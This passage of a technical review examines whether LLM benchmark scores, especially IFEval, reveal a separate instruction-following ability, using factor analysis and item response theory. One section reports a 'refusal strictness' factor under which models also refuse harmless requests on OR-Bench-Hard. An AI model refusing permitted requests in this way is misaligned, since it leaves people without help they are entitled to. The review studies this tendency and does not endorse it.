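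Factor analysis of leaderboard scores can show whether models differ on IFEval in ways that their other scores don't predict. It can't separate compliance ability from task difficulty, because a total score doesn't record which prompts a model failed. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts pair hard tasks with light constraints and the other half pair easy tasks with heavy constraints. If one model passes 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, and another does the reverse, both score 70% and look identical.

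### One dominant factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews several studies that found this pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models, one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. In Ruan and colleagues' data on 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for about 80%.

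Federiakin's results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. One factor explains 77% of the variance, calculated as the average squared loading, across the six benchmarks in version 1 (3,792 models) and 59% across the six in version 2. Only version 2 includes an instruction-following benchmark, IFEval. Most of the other benchmarks also changed, so the lower share can't be attributed to IFEval alone.

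A factor can explain most of the variance and still fit the correlations poorly. The root mean square error of approximation, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.304 for the one-factor model of version 1, and Federiakin treats values of 0.08 or higher as poor.

Kearns argues that dominant factors partly reflect model size. The number of parameters is a known design choice that raises scores on most benchmarks, and nothing comparable exists for people who take an intelligence test. An analysis that leaves size out will attribute its effect to the factor that all the benchmarks share. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each capability depend on size directly:

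$$f_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of parameters in language model $i$, $w_k$ is the effect of size on capability $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the part of that capability that size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can differ in a capability only through $\varepsilon_{ik}$. The benchmark scores depend on the capabilities, and each score includes measurement error.

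Kearns fitted this model to 4,395 language models' scores on 19 subtasks of BBH. It fitted better than ordinary factor models on indices that penalize complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for language model size. It also predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than a method based on principal components.

Model size probably does not fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a curve based on parameter count explained only 25% of the factor's variance. The rest could come from training data, training methods, or real differences in ability between models of equal size.

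BBH questions on the leaderboard are multiple choice. The grading program takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't lose points by answering in the wrong format. BBH therefore can't show whether instruction following requires a separate capability. It is still a useful contrast with IFEval, because whatever both benchmarks measure is unlikely to be a formatting habit.

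### What the general factor leaves unexplained

The table compares the benchmarks in version 2 of the leaderboard by the percentage of each one's variance that Federiakin's single factor does not explain. The last column uses scores that the leaderboard has corrected for guessing on every benchmark here except IFEval and MATH.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected scores | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
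| IFEval | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 73.7 | 67.8 |
| MuSR | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| GPQA | 28.7 | 57.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| BBH | 3.7 | 6.0 |

About two thirds of the variance in IFEval scores is unrelated to general ability, and very little of that is chance due to the limited number of prompts. For a model that scores 40% on 541 prompts, chance contributes a variance of at most about 1/(541 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.008 on the logit scale, while the variance unexplained by general ability is 0.84. The same calculation for MuSR's 756 questions gives 0.0055 out of 0.019, so chance could account for up to 29% of the unexplained variance there.

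Models therefore differ on IFEval in ways that general ability doesn't predict. This is the best evidence in leaderboard data that instruction-following scores vary separately from other scores, but the general-ability factor explains MATH and MuSR about as poorly. The differences could also come from a formatting style that suits the checking programs, or from training on IFEval's constraint types.

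Federiakin next looked for pairs of benchmarks that remained correlated after controlling for the general factor. With uncorrected scores, IFEval had a residual correlation of −0.21 with GPQA and −0.16 with MuSR. With corrected scores, only the correlation with MuSR remained, at −0.11.

Models with high IFEval scores also tend to do better on GPQA and MuSR, but by less than their general ability would predict. In the uncorrected fit, the general factor alone implies a correlation of 0.50 between IFEval and GPQA, and the negative residual lowers it to 0.41. In the corrected fit, the negative residual lowers the correlation between IFEval and MuSR from 0.31 to 0.24. These positive correlations conflict with Federiakin's reading of the negative residuals as a trade-off, in which models that excel on IFEval usually don't excel on GPQA or MuSR.

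The residual correlations also depend on the other scores in the analysis. The uncorrected fit included a positive residual correlation of 0.12 between IFEval and MATH. This term was unnecessary in the corrected fit, even though the IFEval and MATH scores were the same in both. The correction changed only the scores on the other four benchmarks, which changed the general factor.

Federiakin attributes the link with MATH to skill with technical notation such as LaTeX. The link may also arise because IFEval and MATH are the two benchmarks on which models have to write a response instead of choosing an option. For the negative link with MuSR, Federiakin suggests that some developers tune their models for strict, concise compliance and others for open-ended reasoning. The leaderboard totals are not enough to test these explanations.

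### Models with three or four skills

Other researchers fitted several latent skills at once. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, developed a scaling law, a formula that predicts scores from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Benchmark scores depend on a few skills, and each skill depends on size and training text:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{f(i)k} + \beta_{k1}\log s_i + \beta_{k2}\log t_i + \beta_{k3}\log s_i \log t_i$$

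Here $s_i$ is the number of parameters and $t_i$ is the number of training tokens. The intercept $\alpha_{f(i)k}$ is specific to the model's family, such as Llama 3, and covers all other differences between families. A family's base models and its instruction-tuned models count as two families, so each group has its own intercept.

To interpret the skills, they used the model families with results on both versions of the leaderboard, and chose three skills because that number gave the best predictions. They rotated the solution to make the loadings easier to read, then used the loadings to name each skill. GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, BBH, MuSR and both versions of MMLU loaded on "Reasoning". Three tests of common sense and basic science loaded on "Knowledge". IFEval loaded heavily on the third skill, which they called "Instruction Following".

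Instruction tuning raised the third skill in every model family plotted, and its effect was much larger than that of differences in size or training text. SkillEval's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models was consistent with this. But the skill mostly reflects IFEval scores, so this result shows little more than that instruction tuning raises them.

Whether instruction following appears as a separate skill also depends on how many dimensions the researchers allow. With two dimensions, it blends with the other skills, which is expected because three distinct skills can't fit into two dimensions. With four, the interpretation also fails, but an extra dimension should not make a well-defined skill disappear.

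Cai and colleagues also link one of their four skills to IFEval, but they imposed this link by using IFEval as an anchor, so it is not a finding.

The team used the data to help choose the number of skills. Before choosing any anchors, it compared models with one to twelve skills using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The criterion improved sharply up to three skills and leveled off after four. This supports having about four dimensions for the twelve benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that instruction following is one of them.

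Across families, the IFEval skill had a correlation above 0.5 with the skill anchored by HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. If the IFEval skill measures compliance, then compliance is far from independent of other abilities. HellaSwag is only in version 1 of the leaderboard and IFEval only in version 2, so the estimate depends on the overlap between the versions, which is limited to 98 of the 285 language models in the study.

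Cai and colleagues also report that the IFEval skill depends less on model size and training text than the other skills do, which would help distinguish it from them. The coefficient for the logarithm of model size is 0.19 for the IFEval skill, compared with 0.43 for MATH, 0.66 for BBH and 0.84 for HellaSwag.

These coefficients hold only at a reference amount of training text, which appears to be one trillion tokens. For the IFEval skill, size matters more as training text increases. With 15 trillion tokens, its size coefficient would be 0.19 + 0.154 × ln 15 = 0.61, above the 0.50 for MATH. Among models trained on that much text, the IFEval skill therefore seems to grow with size at least as fast as the mathematical skill.

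### An instruction-following factor without IFEval

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. They named the fourth "Instruction following & generation". The 44 tasks do not include IFEval or any other task that checks constraints such as a word limit or a required keyword.

Language models suggested a name for each factor based on its strongest tasks, and the researchers then refined it. A prominent task on the fourth factor is the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call this factor "Truthful Instruction Generation", which fits that task better. A model could do well on the task by avoiding common misconceptions, without being especially good at following constraints.

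Gemini 1.5 Pro also has a large influence on this factor. It scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the other large models were close to average. In a sample of 60, a single score that high accounts for about 45% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models in each of five runs and recovered all eight factors every time. Leaving out Gemini 1.5 Pro would test the fourth factor more directly.

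The paper gives two accounts of what the tasks in each factor have in common. According to the main text, tasks group by shared demands rather than surface features such as format. Its example is that GPQA and TriviaQA, both question-answering benchmarks, load on different factors. But according to an appendix, the tasks with the strongest loadings do group by output format for most factors. Classification tasks load on the first, second and sixth factors and generation tasks on the third, fourth and seventh, while the other two factors mix them.

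Both accounts can be partly right, since each format has several factors. But format is also tied to the grading method. The researchers scored classification tasks mostly by accuracy or a similar measure, and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade most generation tasks. A factor shared by generation tasks could therefore reflect writing ability, a style that DeepSeek-R1 scores highly, or both.

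The way Maimon and colleagues selected models and prompts would also hide some differences in compliance. They rewrote each task's instructions until at least 70% of the outputs from each of ten test models were valid, then kept further models only if at least half of their outputs were valid. This is sensible for measuring task skills because it reduces failures caused by format, but it also removes the least compliant models and makes the instructions easier for the rest to follow.

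### One benchmark cannot define a factor

The studies that include IFEval use it as their only test of stated constraints. A factor is supposed to explain what several scores have in common, so a single benchmark is not enough to define one. If IFEval depends on general ability, a specific compliance trait and other influences found only in IFEval, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{IFEval}) = \lambda_G^2 + \lambda_S^2 + \psi$$

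Correlations with other benchmarks determine the general part of the variance in IFEval scores, $\lambda_G^2$, which is about 0.35 of a total of 1 in Federiakin's corrected fit. They determine only the sum of the other two parts, $\lambda_S^2 + \psi = 0.65$. The correlations would be the same whether the compliance trait accounted for 0.60 of this and quirks of IFEval for 0.05, or the reverse. The earlier calculation limits how much of the 0.65 is chance, but $\psi$ can also include non-random effects, such as a formatting style that happens to suit IFEval's checking programs.

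Sloth's formula has no term for lasting differences between families that affect only one benchmark. If families differ in this way on IFEval, the model can fit those differences only through a skill on which IFEval loads heavily. The third skill may therefore mainly reflect whatever is particular to IFEval rather than an actual skill.

Principal component analysis has a similar weakness because it doesn't separate shared variance from variance specific to one test. When Maimon and colleagues tried it on their data, a single task dominated several components. They prefer factor analysis for this reason, and each of their eight factors uses several tasks. But none of their tasks measures compliance with stated constraints, so their study doesn't solve the problem for IFEval.

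A second benchmark with different constraints, such as IFBench, would help test for a separate instruction-following dimension. If models that score higher on IFEval than their general ability predicts also do so on IFBench, the two benchmarks share something beyond general ability. With the general factor fixed by other benchmarks, the remaining correlation between two tests gives only the product of their loadings on the specific factor. A third test would make it possible to estimate each loading separately. The tests would also need to differ in their grading programs and prompt style, because otherwise the shared factor could reflect a habit that suits all of them.

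### Base and instruction-tuned models in one sample

A sample that mixes base and instruction-tuned models can produce a factor that mainly separates the two groups. Suppose half the models are tuned, tuning raises scores on each of two benchmarks by two within-group standard deviations, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. In the combined sample, their correlation is 0.5, because the tuned models score higher on both. A factor analysis would treat this as a shared trait, although a tuned model's score on one benchmark would not help predict its score on the other.

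The same mixing could create the negative residual between IFEval and MuSR. If tuning raised IFEval scores but slightly lowered MuSR scores at a given level of general ability, the combined sample would show a negative correlation even if neither group did. Federiakin assumes that all models share one set of loadings and notes that this is untested. The paper suggests using mixture models next to look for groups of language models with different loadings.

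The next table shows how the studies handle both problems.

| Study | Tests of stated constraints | Base and instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | IFEval | Together, as separate families |
| Cai and colleagues | IFEval | Together, as separate families |
| Federiakin | IFEval | Together |
| Maimon and colleagues | None | Instruction-tuned only |
| Kearns | None | Together |

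Treating the tuned versions as separate families gives each family its own level of every skill, but it does not remove the effect of tuning, because the loadings and the correlations between skills are still estimated from all the families together. In Cai and colleagues' comparison of Yi-1.5 with Yi-1.5-chat, the tuned models were clearly better on the IFEval skill and differed little on the other three. Across many families, differences like this could produce much of the evidence for a separate dimension.

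A dimension that mostly separates base from tuned models may still reflect, in part, a real difference in compliance ability, because developers use instruction tuning partly to make models follow instructions. But tuning also changes where a response stops and how it is laid out. Such a dimension is also of little use to a developer choosing between two tuned models.

Only Maimon and colleagues restrict their sample to instruction-tuned models, and they include no test of whether models follow stated constraints. Fitting Sloth or Federiakin's model to the tuned models alone would show whether IFEval scores still vary separately from scores on the other benchmarks. An analyst could also keep the base models and add instruction-tuning status to the formula alongside size and training text. Cai and colleagues list instruction tuning among the factors they would like to add.

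Training experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare the same model before and after a change. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on constraint checks, its IFEval score rose while its rating for general answer quality fell. Tülu 3 was already instruction-tuned, so the result can't be explained by a difference between base and tuned models. Training can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions, but this experiment doesn't measure how much they vary independently across the models on a leaderboard.

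## Existing item response studies of language models and the data they need

Unlike benchmark totals, item-level data show which prompts a model failed. Researchers have fitted item response models to such data mainly to shorten benchmarks, find faulty items and work out what safety tests measure. Most of these studies estimate one ability per language model on each benchmark, and none has separate scores for following the constraint and answering correctly on the same prompt.

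### Shorter benchmarks

Running thousands of questions on every new model is expensive, so several teams use IRT to choose a small subset that predicts the full score. tinyBenchmarks, from 2024, uses about 100 items per benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that the tinyBenchmarks IRT model has up to 15 latent traits, estimated from 395 language models. An online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that metabench, from 2025, cut the 28,632 items in six benchmarks to less than 3%.

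Both subsets are fixed, whereas ATLAS, the system introduced in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, picks each item based on the model's earlier answers. It starts with an item of average difficulty and updates the ability estimate after every answer. It then draws the next item at random from the five most informative items at the new estimate. It stops once the model has answered at least 30 items and the standard error is small enough.

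The ATLAS team fitted a three-parameter item response model, which includes a guessing rate for each item, to results from more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. They estimated one ability per language model on each benchmark. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 items differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average.

None of the five benchmarks tests stated constraints, so ATLAS can't separate compliance from task difficulty. The 15 traits in tinyBenchmarks wouldn't help either without anchor items to define what they measure. ATLAS also reports that the tinyBenchmarks model fits very badly, with a root mean square error of approximation between 364 and 647, which is high enough to suggest that the calculation broke down.

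Using a one-trait model to shorten a test can remove the evidence for a second trait. ATLAS discards items whose correlation with the total score is below 0.1. In a benchmark with many answer items and a few constraint checks, this rule could discard the checks because they measure a different trait.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a similar effect. The model ranking from their short truthfulness test had a correlation of 0.73 with the full TruthfulQA ranking. When they spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. Evaluators building a short compliance test should therefore choose its constraint checks separately from its other items.

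### Faulty items and faulty checks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models. They give each model one ability and each item four parameters:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = c_j + (d_j-c_j)\,\sigma(a_j(\theta_i-\beta_j))$$

Here $c_j$ is the guessing rate and $d_j$ is the ceiling, the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. After estimating the abilities, Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the pass rate falls as ability rises. If that version fits better, stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones, and the key is probably wrong.

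GPT-5.4 labeled 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having wrong answer keys. It based these labels on the combined judgments of several strong models, so the detection method and the reference labels both depend on strong models disagreeing with the key. Simply ranking items by disagreement among the ten best models reached 91.5%, so IRT adds little to the detection.

The method could also find faulty constraint checks, such as a word counter that rejects correct counts. However, it can flag a valid check as faulty if the ability scale mostly reflects task competence. For example, the models that are best at math might reason at length and therefore break a ban on commas more often. The pass rate on that check would then fall as ability rises, and the analyst might delete a good measure of compliance. Estimating compliance ability from other constraint checks first would reduce this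 risk.

Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores answers for use in training, agreed with the suspected wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them. The same comparison could be made on IFEval, where a language model that passes faulty checks unusually often may have adapted to the checking program rather than learned to follow the constraint.

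In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues used a neural network called PSN-IRT to fit the same four-parameter formula to responses from 12 models on 41,871 items. The items came from 11 benchmarks, none of which tests compliance with stated constraints. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0, so they concluded that the benchmarks were too easy.

The 12 results per item are too few to support such a precise conclusion. If several strong models fail an item, the item could have a high difficulty or a low ceiling in the formula, and 12 results rarely distinguish the two. When Zhou and colleagues refitted PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items, the new parameter estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But each fit used the same 12 models, so this doesn't show that a different set of models would give similar parameters.

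*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits an item response model to benchmarks including IFEval, also with 12 language models. It repeats the fit 12 times, leaving out a different language model each time, to test how much the difficulty estimates depend on any one of them. Even a stable estimate for an IFEval prompt combines the difficulty of its task with that of its constraints.

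### Latent traits in safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 language models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the eight ability estimates for each of the 134 language models with complete scores. Three factors explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for one factor. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

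They also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to the items. A higher log-likelihood is better, and so is a lower Bayesian information criterion.

| Traits | Log-likelihood for held-out models | Bayesian information criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 582,976 |

The held-out results improve up to four traits, while the information criterion is best with two. The researchers therefore firmly conclude only that there are at least two traits.

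The three factors also match how the benchmarks are graded. Language models grade all four benchmarks on the refusal factor. Both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor are graded by searching responses for fixed strings, and the two on the truthfulness factor use a classifier and a text-similarity score. Some of the separation between the factors may therefore come from the grading methods.

The refusal factor has better support than the other two. It raises scores on tests of refusing harmful requests and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A general tendency to refuse would have this effect.

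A compliance test would face the same problem with graders if a program checked the constraints and a language model graded the answers. Two factors could then reflect two kinds of grader. Using both kinds of grader for at least some constraints would help rule this out.

The safety study can't separate compliance ability from task difficulty, because its items don't combine tasks with constraints such as word limits. Refusal strictness is closer to the willingness trait in a response tree, although a model that refuses dangerous requests won't necessarily refuse to write a difficult lipogram.

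### What saturation costs

The number of items a test needs depends on how hard they are for the model. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}}$$

Suppose a test has 25 constraint checks, roughly the number IFEval has for each constraint type. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each check, the standard error of its ability estimate is $1/\sqrt{25 \times 0.25} = 0.40$. If it has a 95% chance, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25 \times 0.0475} = 0.92$.

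| Chance of passing each check | Standard error from 25 checks | Checks needed for a standard error of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 40 |
| 95% | 0.92 | 132 |
| 99% | 2.01 | 632 |

These are best cases. Checks on the same response often depend on each other, which reduces the information they provide. Checks of unequal difficulty also provide less information than equally difficult checks with the same average pass rate.

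Even the full set of 541 IFEval prompts hardly shows which of two models is better if one passes 96.5% and the other 96.0%. If all prompts are equally difficult, the models' abilities differ by 0.14 with a standard error of 0.32.

Comparing a model's compliance with its task competence is even harder, because both estimates have errors. If a model passes 95% of 25 constraint checks and answers 50% of 25 task questions correctly, the gap between the two abilities has a standard error of 1.00. Replacing the easy constraints with ones the model meets half the time would reduce the standard error to 0.57 without making the test longer.

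### How many models a fit needs

Adding items makes ability estimates more precise, but estimating an item's properties more precisely takes more language models. The Rasch formula for standard error has the same form for difficulty as for ability, so if 25 models each have a 50% chance of passing an item, the standard error of its difficulty is also at least 0.40.

The two-parameter model needs more data because it also estimates discrimination. The table shows the smallest possible standard errors for an item with average difficulty and a discrimination of 1, assuming that abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and are known exactly.

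| Language models | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Published guidance agrees with these figures. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a simulation study by Jiang and others in which 30 test takers were too few to recover item parameters well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) write in *Item Response Scaling Laws* that even 100 people are typically too few for IRT in human testing. The failure of Vasileva's two-parameter fit to 15 models is therefore unsurprising.

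Some studies still use very small samples. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter item response models to 18 leading language models, with one ability for each domain, such as coding or math. It penalized extreme parameter values, which keeps the estimates finite but adds no information about the items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of such penalties by randomly splitting their models into two halves. They chose the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, then estimated the same items' discrimination in the other. The items kept 68% of their discrimination with a penalty and 28% without one.

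Fisher information grows with the square of discrimination, so a loss of discrimination matters a lot when an analyst chooses items for a short test. An item that keeps 28% of its estimated discrimination provides about 8% of the expected information if its pass rate is the same. Even with the penalty, it provides only about 46%.

Fitting a multidimensional item response model takes more language models when the traits are more strongly correlated. If an item depends on both compliance and competence, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated slope by about $1/(1-\rho^2)$, as in ordinary regression. If 100 language models would be enough with uncorrelated traits, the same precision would require about 156 at a correlation of 0.6 and 1,450 at 0.965.

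Fitting a cognitive diagnosis model requires enough language models with each combination of skills. Under DINA, only language models with both compliance and task competence provide information about the slip rate of an item that requires both. If 20% of 200 language models have both skills and the slip rate is 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is at least $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/40} = 0.06$. With 15 language models, only three would have both skills, and the standard error would be at least 0.23.

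Sample size guidelines from human testing are only a rough guide for language models, whose abilities often don't follow a normal distribution. Jiang and others recommend that researchers simulate data from their fitted model and check whether a new fit recovers the parameters. *Model or Scaffold?* does this. For a compliance study, the simulation should include the real pass rates and the expected correlation between the traits, because an evenly difficult test would make the method look better than it is.

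### Many models, few families

Many language models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so they often make the same mistakes. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and two models from the same family have a correlation of $r$ in their results on an item after accounting for ability, they provide about as much information on that item as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

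independent models. With families of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 models count for about 208. With a correlation of 0.5, they count for only 95.

Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models so that every pair's item results had a correlation below 0.8. The highest correlation was still 0.78, so their 114 models may provide less information than 114 independent ones. Discarding every related model would also remove useful comparisons, such as comparing a base model with a version trained only on constraints.

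The hardest items can also differ between model families. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this differential item functioning in five families, including Llama and Qwen. They added a term to the log-odds for how much easier an item is for a family than its models' abilities predict. Their data had 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, but to compare rankings they kept one model for each combination of owner and family, which left 204 to 673.

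They then rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family differences, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty about the same. To avoid choosing items that suited the models being ranked, they used models from one group of owners to choose the items and ranked models from the other. The table shows how often two models from different families switched places when their original scores were within one percentage point.

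| Benchmark | Items with small family differences | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, the order of closely matched models depended strongly on whether the test included items with large family differences. The overall rankings changed little. In those four benchmarks, pairs from the same family also switched order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items, so family differences explain only part of the effect.

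No family had an advantage on every benchmark. The new rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because an item may favor a family that is better at the skill the item is meant to test.

Zheng and Yang's method could show whether IFEval's checks favor a model family whose usual formatting happens to satisfy them, though Zheng and Yang did not test stated constraints. The analyst would first need to estimate compliance ability from constraints that don't depend on that formatting.

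### Repeated runs and fractional scores

Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt many times without earlier answers affecting later ones. The share of runs that meet a constraint is a fractional score, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. For multiple-choice questions, the probability the model assigns to the correct option provides a similar score without repeated runs. This method doesn't work for a word limit, because the model has to write the whole response before a program can check its length.

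Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine both kinds of score in a two-parameter model. If $q_{ij}$ is the observed score and $\mu_{ij}$ is the predicted chance of success, each result adds this term to the quantity that the fit maximizes:

$$q_{ij}\log\mu_{ij} + (1-q_{ij})\log(1-\mu_{ij})$$

When $q_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log-likelihood. In their simulations, which started with 100 models with pass-or-fail scores, adding 50 models with probability scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail scores. This advantage depends on the simulated probabilities being less noisy than the pass-or-fail results.

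Truong and colleagues report a much larger gain from fractional scores. In their simulation of a Rasch model, scores from two test takers recovered the item difficulties with an error below 0.05, and they write that pass-or-fail scores needed at least 64 test takers for similar accuracy. But 64 pass-or-fail results can't give a standard error below 0.25, and an error of 0.05 would take at least 1,600.

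But their fractional scores had little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a constraint that a model meets half the time, that precision takes 2,500 runs. Two models would need 5,000 runs per item, compared with 1,600 runs for 1,600 models run once each. Repeated runs reduce the number of models required, but not the total number of runs.

Repeated runs also can't replace different prompts. Suppose a model consistently does worse than expected on some prompts and better on others, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds across prompts. For checks with a pass rate near 50%, running 25 prompts ten times each estimates the model's general compliance ability with a standard error of about $\sqrt{(0.4+1)/25} = 0.24$. Running 250 different prompts once each reduces the standard error to about $\sqrt{(4+1)/250} = 0.14$.

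Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated runs of a model do not create new independent test takers. Even if an analyst measured compliance and competence perfectly in 15 unrelated models and found a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.85. With 134 unrelated models, it would run from 0.48 to 0.70.

Scores from different sources may not be comparable either. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU option probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with pass-or-fail results from HELM, another public evaluation project. For the 22 models in both sources, the HELM results tended to give higher ability estimates. One reason is that a model can choose the correct option every time while assigning it a probability of only 60%.

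The share of constraints met in one response is another kind of fractional score, but it does not show which constraints failed. An analyst who wants to distinguish constraint types should average each check separately over repeated runs.

### Public item-level data

Public item-level data already cover many models, but mostly on knowledge and reasoning tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset has results from 11 to 252 models, so some have far too few models for a two-parameter fit. Zheng and Yang took their much larger response matrices from RouterEval, another public collection.

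Pass-or-fail results alone can be misleading. OpenEval analyzed a deduction task from bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, and found that the items formed three clusters that almost perfectly matched their correct answers, with "sheep" items in one, "wolf" items in another, and mostly "mouse" or "cat" items in the third. An analyst without the item texts might have taken the clusters for three reasoning skills, but the models may only have differed in which animals they tended to name.

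A compliance study needs a separate result for each constraint check. IFEval's checking programs produce these results, but many analyses combine them into one result per prompt, as SkillEval did. OpenEval's format allows several scores per response, so it could store every check separately, though the examples in its paper come from other kinds of benchmark, such as MMLU-Pro.

OpenEval also stores the response text and the settings used to generate it. An analyst could rerun the checking programs on the text of IFEval responses and recover every constraint result without querying the models again. Grading the answers to the underlying tasks would take more work, because IFEval has no answer key for them.
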